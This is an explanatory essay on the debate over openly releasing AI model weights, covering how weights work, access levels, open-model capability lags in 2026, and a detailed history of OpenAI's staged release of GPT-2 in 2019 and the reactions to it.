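# The debate over open release of powerful AI models, and how early risk warnings were received

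## What it means to release a model openly

Since 2019, AI researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether developers should publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. The dispute is specifically about publishing a model's weights. People who favour publication point to scientific scrutiny, competition and the danger of leaving a powerful technology in a few hands. People who oppose it, at least for the most capable models, fear that it will help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

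### What the weights are

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in a network affects another. When a user types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. To train the model, an algorithm runs it on vast amounts of text, measures how wrong each prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

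That list contains most of what is expensive to produce in a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the result costs almost nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest downloadable model in early December 2026. It has about three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

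People who use a model through its developer's website send text to the company's computers and get text back, but never receive the model's weights. People who have downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees the questions or the answers. This privacy matters to a hospital that may not send its records to another firm, and just as much to someone who wants to hide what they are doing. Anyone with the weights can keep using them for as long as they have the file, even if the company withdraws the model from sale or goes bankrupt.

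People who download a model's weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This changes the weights and therefore how the model behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

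Storing a model made of three trillion numbers is cheap, but running it at a useful speed takes a cluster of specialised chips. Users without a cluster have to rent one or go to a hosting company that runs the model for them. But an August 2025 estimate by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) within a year or less.

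### From closed to open

Developers can choose among many degrees of access to a model. At one extreme, nobody outside the company can use it. For example, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that keeps a database of AI models, listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased in May 2026.

Companies commonly sell access to a model through a paid interface. Customers type into an app, or their own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and they pay by the amount of text. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 this way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but customers can use the altered model only through the developer.

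Structured access means letting outsiders use or study a model under conditions, without giving them the weights. The conditions can be fairly light, as when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outsiders through an interface in 2020. OpenAI's rules forbade uses such as targeted political messaging, and it monitored customers so that it could step in. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats this as an experiment in governance as well as a way to make money. The conditions can also be severe. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites this as an example of a company withholding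 a model because of risk.

All of these are closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading example, but it began as a closed model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it on 23 October 2026 for use through the company's own apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Until then, outsiders had to pay to use it. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it cost $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

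Open weights often come with a licence that limits what users may do, so Epoch AI separates "restricted" open weights, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, from "unrestricted" ones, such as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. The distinction matters much more to a company with a legal department than to an anonymous user who has the weights and intends to break the law.

People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. In ordinary software, open source means that the developer publishes the human-readable code from which the program is built, under a licence that lets others use, change and share it. Weights are poor source code because nobody can read them and see how the model came to behave as it does. The nearest equivalent would be the training code and data. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's policy website, divides a model into code, documentation and data (counting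 the weights as data), and a developer can publish or withhold each part separately. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models with weights and the code to run them, but without the training code and under a restrictive licence, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source.

Full open source here means publishing a model's weights, training code and training data under a permissive licence. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did this with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Few developers of large models release this much, and researchers and standards bodies still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose for a model to count as open source. When a developer releases only the weights, users cannot trace what went into the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American, "We might not know what's in there,"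 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### Why a release cannot be undone

The most important distinction in the debate is between closed models of every kind and models with downloadable weights. The developer of a closed model keeps some control after launch. According to Zhang, it can still update the filters that screen requests and answers, revoke a customer's access, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut the whole system down. Publishing the weights ends this control for that model, because every one of these measures depends on requests passing through the developer's computers.

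Websites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers, who may not bother to look further. It does little to stop determined misusers, since anyone who has already downloaded the files can upload them elsewhere or share them privately. When the developer of an open-weight model fixes a flaw, it can publish the new version but cannot make anybody adopt it, and products that other firms have built on the old version keep the flaw. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

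Misuse is harder to measure when a model's weights are openly released. A company that runs a closed service can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds, but no central record exists for an open-weight model running on private machines. Hosting companies can monitor their own customers, but not people who run the model themselves. A shortage of documented misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones, and a rise in misuse would take longer to notice.

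Releasing a model by mistake is also harder to correct than withholding it by mistake. A developer that keeps a model closed today can publish it next month, after more testing, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. This does not show that waiting is right, because delay keeps the weights from everyone who would have used them.

A closed model can also leave its owner's control if thieves copy its weights or an employee leaks them, and it would then be as hard to recall as a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

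### The publishing custom of AI research

Publishing models began as a scientific habit that formed with hardly any thought of misuse. In the typical project Shevlane describes, researchers change how they train or build a model, compare its scores on standard tasks with those of similar models, and write up the result as a short paper for one of the field's big conferences. They then upload the code, and often the trained model, to a public website and link to it in the paper.

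The first purpose of open release is to let other researchers check a claim. A claim that a new method beats an old one means little if nobody else can run the method. Code serves roughly the same purpose as a biologist's lab notebook, and in 2021 NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference in the field, told authors that it was "best practice for responsible research" to include code wherever a main result depended on an experiment. For a small model the code is enough, because other researchers can train their own copy. Retraining a large model could take weeks and thousands of dollars or more, so the community came to expect the weights as well. According to Shevlane, the best description of a trained model is the model itself, and publishing it lets others confirm that it performs as its makers say.

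The custom also lets researchers build on one another's work without asking permission. Once a paper is published, its authors can demand a citation under the conference system, but they have no right to stop others from using the ideas. Researchers are rewarded through publications and citations, which bring status, jobs and promotion in company laboratories as well as universities, and the web page that hosts a model typically lists the paper to cite. A researcher who withholds a model therefore gives up some credit and asks colleagues to take a result on trust.

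Researchers didn't always follow the custom. Google and Facebook, for example, kept some in-house data sets to themselves. AI researchers also usually uploaded a finished product, unlike open-source programmers, who work with volunteers to improve a shared project. But the expectation was strong, and Shevlane found that it included no particular consideration of risk to society. Reviewers asked whether a model performed as its authors claimed and whether they had cited the right papers. Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to change how AI researchers share their work because of what others might do with it.

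### Who publishes weights now, and how good the models are

By 2026 the most consequential releases came from companies with commercial reasons for them. The leading American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models private, though OpenAI and Google also offer weaker open-weight families. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories publish weights partly because American export controls limit the advanced chips they can get, and publishing lets other firms' data centres serve the model. In July 2026, for example, demand for Kimi K3 forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Moonshot can offer the weights as a free download and still sell subscriptions and API access.

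How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on how one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, since the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind.

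| Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

Raschka's figures for these releases, which run from 2024 to December 2026, don't show the gap narrowing steadily. Neither do Epoch AI's averages, which were about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. So Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), written when Kimi K3 appeared in July, was exaggerated, although the model did beat leading American ones in a test of front-end coding.

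Other testers find a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching closed models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%. In a separate July assessment, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

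CAISI's findings call for some caution because it is a government body judging a rival country's products. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests), found the same pattern, with open models lagging by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests probably measure general ability better, because developers can tune their models to public tests and the questions from those tests can leak into training data.

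In late 2026, open-weight models seem to lag closed models by three to eight months. Barry estimated in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the lag in hacking ability was six to seven months, towards the upper end of that range. All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

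## GPT-2 in 2019: a warning and its reception

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model named GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. This was the first serious challenge to the custom of publishing everything. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation had previously given safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over the next nine months, ending with the full one in November.

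The most detailed account of the episode is Shevlane's thesis. Between 2019 and 2021, he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people from universities and company laboratories, including OpenAI, and gave most of them pseudonyms. He also collected thousands of tweets. He met some interviewees at conferences and found others by emailing conference paper authors in bulk. Most of those he emailed never replied, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publishing. The interviews are therefore a good guide to how people made decisions and what they argued, but a poor guide to how many researchers held each view.

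### The 2018 report on malicious use

Before GPT-2, much discussion of AI safety concerned a future superintelligent machine pursuing goals its makers never intended. In a 2016 Quora post, the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow called this view "dangerously limited". He thought the most important problem was people deliberately using AI to do harm. Shevlane found no use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" before Goodfellow's post.

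In 2018, Miles Brundage and many co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most were academics at Oxford and Cambridge, and some worked at OpenAI. The paper argued that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can often help and harm. A program that searches software for security holes is useful to both a network's defenders and its attackers, and a drone that can deliver a package needs little change to deliver a bomb. The paper also observed that AI spreads quickly. Attackers may struggle to get powerful computers or drones, but researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, helped by the code that comes with many papers.

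Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence their priorities, and that they learn from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. They also asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, but did not answer. Soon afterwards OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Shevlane knew of no other prominent laboratory saying so publicly at the time. Brundage later joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision.

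### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI's staff experimented with GPT-2 throughout 2018. A senior member of the laboratory, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered describing it to people as "deep fakes for text" and asking whether that was something to worry about. Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, then alarmed colleagues by posting samples with a note of how many attempts each had taken.

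OpenAI held GPT-2 back only partly out of fear of the model itself. Cameron also called the decision "symbolic". AI was improving quickly, and Cameron thought laboratories had to start changing their publication habits while doing so still looked like "a big joke", or they would not be ready when it mattered. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote about a related model and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron concluded that other laboratories were about to start talking about such systems, and that OpenAI should speak first and "try and frame this".

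### What OpenAI said and withheld

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, and OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines of text, it could continue for a page or more. In the best-known sample, the prompt described scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, a plausible name and workplace, but it also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on common topics, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

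OpenAI published a technical paper, some code and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters (117 million by its first count). It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared misuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the larger models would initially limit how many organisations could publish such a model and give the field time to discuss what these models meant for society.

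In its announcement, OpenAI called both the decision and its discussion of it an experiment, and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish. In a discussion that VentureBeat reported, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

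Little of this doubt appeared in the headlines. Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's announcement never used the words "too dangerous", but OpenAI did say it was withholding the model because of "malicious applications". It had also let a few reporters try the full model before other researchers could, which many researchers took as a slight. When the full model came out in November, HotHardware's *OpenAI's Dangerous Text-Generating AI Goes Live* still said that OpenAI had originally believed GPT-2 "was too dangerous", and people later cited the episode as a false alarm on that understanding.

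### The objections

Many language researchers thought GPT-2 was nothing special. A few days after the announcement, Zachary Lipton, an academic machine-learning researcher, wrote on the blog Approximately Correct that GPT-2 was good work but "science-as-usual", a step along a path the whole field was already on. He argued that any of dozens of equally strong groups might have produced it within a month or two, so withholding one copy would achieve nothing. Lipton had considered fake text a real danger since 2015, when he trained a model to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

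The test scores give this objection mixed support. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On one set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5 against a previous best of 18.3, and a researcher joked on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use a long passage to predict a word, the best perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. Most of the improvement came from more data and computing power rather than a new method. GPT-2 was therefore unremarkable as science and easy to copy, but it kept long texts coherent much better than earlier models did, which is what matters for faking news.

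Other critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused it of using the danger as clickbait. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. The fake articles could well have worried OpenAI's staff, but the laboratory had a history of promoting immature work on its blog, and the big news stories had appeared at the same moment as the announcement. Shevlane points out that any such warning also invites suspicion, because a laboratory that calls its model new enough to be dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough.

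Cameron's account suggests that the critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, though at least as much for a change in publishing habits as for the model. Whether the model was risky is a separate question, on which Anandkumar told Axios, "We're still very far away from the risks."

Critics also raised more practical objections to the restriction. Anandkumar said in a discussion reported by VentureBeat that it would harm students and academics with the fewest resources, while malicious actors could rebuild the model from the paper and blog post. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, called it a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without any real long-term gain in safety.

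The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the same complaint and asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. It also objected to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for the practice of reporting a flaw to the software's maker, waiting for a fix and then publishing. Fake news has no maker who can issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF added that OpenAI had offered only a list of bullet points as a risk assessment.

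In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019), an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against this kind of technology. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict the materials and the knowledge. But a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren do the same, but it did society relatively little harm because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way, and thought open release would speed this up by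 letting artists and hobbyists show the public what the technology could do.

Zhang allowed that a short delay might be sensible even for a deceptive technology, to stop a quick attacker from acting before the public caught up. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 warranted such a delay, he wanted it to commit to a release date. He also argued that the model's output was too incoherent to misuse directly, but this argument weakened after publication, when Alec Radford of OpenAI told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

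### The defenders and the undecided

The Gradient also published a reply, Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman, a Stanford student, worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, which means faking public support for a cause. During the American debate over net neutrality, someone had sent regulators a flood of fake comments, which could be recognized as fake because they were nearly identical. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 could produce any number of short, different and believable ones. Its trouble with consistency would be harder to notice in short texts.

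Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because photographs usually support a claim made in words, while words carry most of what people tell one another. A reader who knows that any comment might be fake still can't tell which ones are. Websites could verify every user, but users would lose their anonymity. People could also listen only to those they already trust, but this would create echo chambers. Zelikman's argument seems to me the better one for comments and reviews, where people are persuaded by the number of voices. Zhang's is stronger for a single sensational story, which readers can check elsewhere.

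Zelikman conceded that a copy of GPT-2 would probably appear within months, and that governments and large companies could already build their own. He still thought the decision to withhold the full model was worthwhile as practice. GPT-2 had real but limited consequences, and he wanted researchers and lawmakers to use it to work out their expectations before a harder case arrived.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had warned about their misuse. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of making a copy. OpenAI had trained its previous model on 8 graphics chips for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so a copy would need about 80 chips for a month. Renting a server with 8 chips cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a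 month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. A patient group could instead buy 8 chips and spend about $20,000 over ten months.

From these sums, Howard concluded that the world would get at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But he also concluded that the most likely serious misuser was a foreign government trying to swing an election, and that a cost of $100,000 would not stop a government but would stop small organisations that might use the same tools to detect and answer propaganda. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." Within a week he was leaning towards OpenAI, telling Axios that it had done the right thing "even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

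People who worked on AI policy responded more favourably, and CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, later described their reactions in 2019 as largely positive. Many of them did not think GPT-2 was especially risky either, but they were glad that a laboratory had begun to develop rules for publishing research that could do harm. Policy specialists and machine-learning researchers could disagree about the decision even when they agreed about the model, because the researchers were mostly judging whether GPT-2 justified an exception to their custom, while the policy specialists were judging whether the exception set a useful precedent.

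### Staged release

The February announcement contained no plan to publish the larger models, only a promise to discuss the matter again in six months. In May OpenAI adopted staged release, publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones while watching for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters and said it had considered how easily people could use each size to generate coherent text, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what uses it had seen so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

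OpenAI also began sharing the larger models privately with selected researchers while everyone else waited. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well detectors worked on text from fine-tuned versions of the model. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague had pointed out in April how far OpenAI was from having enough research to make good decisions.

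### Whether the delay held

Staged release could work only if other groups able to build a similar model also held theirs back. The table shows what people could download during 2019.

| 2019 | From OpenAI | From others |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | – |
| May | GPT-2, 355 million | Smaller Grover models and their training code |
| August | GPT-2, 774 million | Brown students' copy, 1.5 billion |
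| September | – | Salesforce's CTRL, 1.6 billion; the largest Grover model |
| November | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | – |

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Grover on news articles, so that a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team also turned Grover into a detector of fake articles, and Zellers argued that researchers could not have found such defences without a model to study.

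The team held back the largest version, as OpenAI had, but published the code for training one. Zellers also sent the largest model to researchers who asked by email, after looking up their names on Google. Shevlane considered this very insecure. Grover existed partly because of OpenAI's own restrictions. When Zellers' group asked for access to GPT-2, OpenAI offered a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any way to change how the program picked each word. The group could not do its research that way, so it built its own model.

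In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using about $43,000 of computing time that Google gave him for free. Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the mystery around the model made copying it more attractive to him.

Leahy emailed OpenAI and spoke the next day to Jack Clark, its head of policy. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took them seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Buck conceded that publishing this model would do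 little direct harm, but argued that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and needed to be able to take their time without pressure from their peers. Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that the prevailing rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". If a more cautious norm was starting to form, he did not want to become famous as the first person to break it.

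Leahy's copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. In the *Addendum* to his announcement, he wrote that this did not affect his main arguments and that releasing the model would undermine his message. His decision not to release it is therefore good evidence that persuasion can work, but it did little to prolong the delay.

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. On most tests it scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI had not given them access. They too used free computing from Google, about $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could train a copy for under $10,000. Google had a commercial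 reason to be generous, because it was competing with Nvidia to sell computing for AI. For a time, Google's chips were the easiest way to train models of this kind. According to Gokaslan, Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly.

In September, Salesforce, a business-software company, followed with a language model called CTRL. Users could choose the style of its text, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, whereas critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist. Salesforce's researchers asked users not to use CTRL to promote violence or hatred, and acknowledged that the request had no legal force. They had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

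Several companies did hold back. Hugging Face, which was otherwise committed to open publication, declined to release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were overstating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia published code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of large language models in early 2020. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind those models, so the two companies' motives are uncertain.

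He calls staged release a partial success, and estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2, longer than Lipton's "month or two". By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had privately replicated GPT-2, so Lipton was right that many groups could build it, but he underestimated how many would choose not to publish. Bowman and Anandkumar were right about the harm to researchers, and both Grover and the Brown copy show that shutting researchers out also shortened the delay.

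### What OpenAI found

OpenAI reported on its research in August and again in November. Its partners at Cornell had asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% said GPT-2's articles were, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the first round of the Cornell experiments used 125 people for each version of a story, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In groups that size, chance alone could shift such percentages by seven or eight points.

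By November the Cornell researchers had compared the credibility of three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. A weakness in this reasoning is that each release raises the baseline for the next, which will look like a small addition even if the whole series amounts to a large change.

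Machine-written text proved difficult to detect. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of automatic detectors in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, and thought a usable system would need 99.9% or more. On a website that receives a million genuine comments a day, a detector that is wrong about 5% of them would flag 50,000 as machine-written, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. In November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone. Fine-tuning the model or changing how it selected words made its text harder to detect. This counts against the hope Grover had raised that publishing a model would also supply the defence.

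OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that they had done so. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to generate propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Its evidence covered nine months, and the most capable version was public for less than three of them, only as copies made by other people. The findings fit the critics' view that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but they can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

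OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release so that developers of more powerful models would have a complete example to learn from.

Later writers discussed this example of staged release and its problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) includes a proposal for a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Without one, outside testers might fear losing their access if they published something unflattering. Even a developer with a careful plan can lose control of the timing. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it first as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

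## Openness as scientific practice, and why warnings were heard as distrust

The researchers who objected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 were defending open release, a custom with scientific benefits. Those benefits have grown since, because scientists in many fields now run experiments on language models or use them as research tools.

### What science gains from published weights

The most basic benefit of openness is that other people can repeat an experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard with a closed model. A company can change the model behind a product's name without telling anyone. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A company can also retire a model. It has retired both of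 those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can now rerun that part of the experiment. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version.

It is also hard to tell what an experiment on a closed model has measured. The product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, content filters, web search or a calculator, so a good score in arithmetic might come from the calculator. Users of a chat product see only the text, not the probability the model gave each possible word. Someone studying medical diagnosis would want those probabilities to judge how confident the model was. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it calculated.

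Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models have some use in research. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Closed models could also be used to measure and compare behaviour if providers let users run an exact version, without the added parts, and kept it available for years. But Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that guaranteed lasting access to exact versions. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, and sometimes the training data and code.

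Access to the weights also helps outsiders look for flaws. They can trace which internal calculations lead to a harmful answer. They can also devise stronger attacks on a model's safeguards than they could by typing questions, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that regulators and civil-society groups can join academics in this testing.

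It is less certain that such study produces a defence. Rowan Zellers had argued that researchers needed models like Grover to build detectors, and many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed later repeated the argument. One, whom he calls Samwell, thought it was "motivated reasoning", since giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane put a similar case to Zellers, asking why releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous if releasing a text generator with a detector makes it safer. Zellers agreed that he would not give everyone machine guns, but said he would give them to researchers. His answer is a good argument for letting researchers study a dangerous model, but it doesn't support giving everyone the weights.

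Open release also helps groups with little money. A small university department can download a model it could never afford to train, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that doing so usually avoids a fee for each use. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make the same point about communities in poor regions, which might otherwise have no part in developing AI. But a department with one graphics card gains far more from a small open-weight model than from one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it would have to pay to run elsewhere.

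Scientists already rely heavily on open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used language models in research. In the first half of 2026, 87% of the papers that used several model families included an open-weight one. Among papers that used a single family, which are more often applied work, the share was 44%. Dunivin warns against reading this as a turn towards open science. Alibaba's Qwen models account for half of the open-weight choices in the single-family papers, and researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Price, language and availability probably matter as much as a commitment to open science.

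Most of these benefits require some good open-weight models, but not the weights of every model. A linguist who needs a fixed version to experiment on can use one that is a year old. The main exception is research on the flaws of the most capable models, because an older or weaker model may not have the same flaws.

### Four views of science and society

OpenAI's staged release policy was based on the assumption that research can harm society directly, and that scientists can limit the harm by choosing what to publish and when. Shevlane found that researchers attacked the policy based on four other views of how science and society are related.

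Some believed that the knowledge scientists produce is nearly always good for the world. Shevlane asked Heydan, the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, what to do with a model that seemed likely to do more harm than good. Heydan could not imagine such a model, and said that even Einstein and Feynman still felt their work on nuclear technology had been good for the world. Shevlane notes that this appears wrong. Einstein had not worked on the bomb but had signed a letter recommending it, and he later called the letter a great mistake. Feynman fell into a deep depression after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

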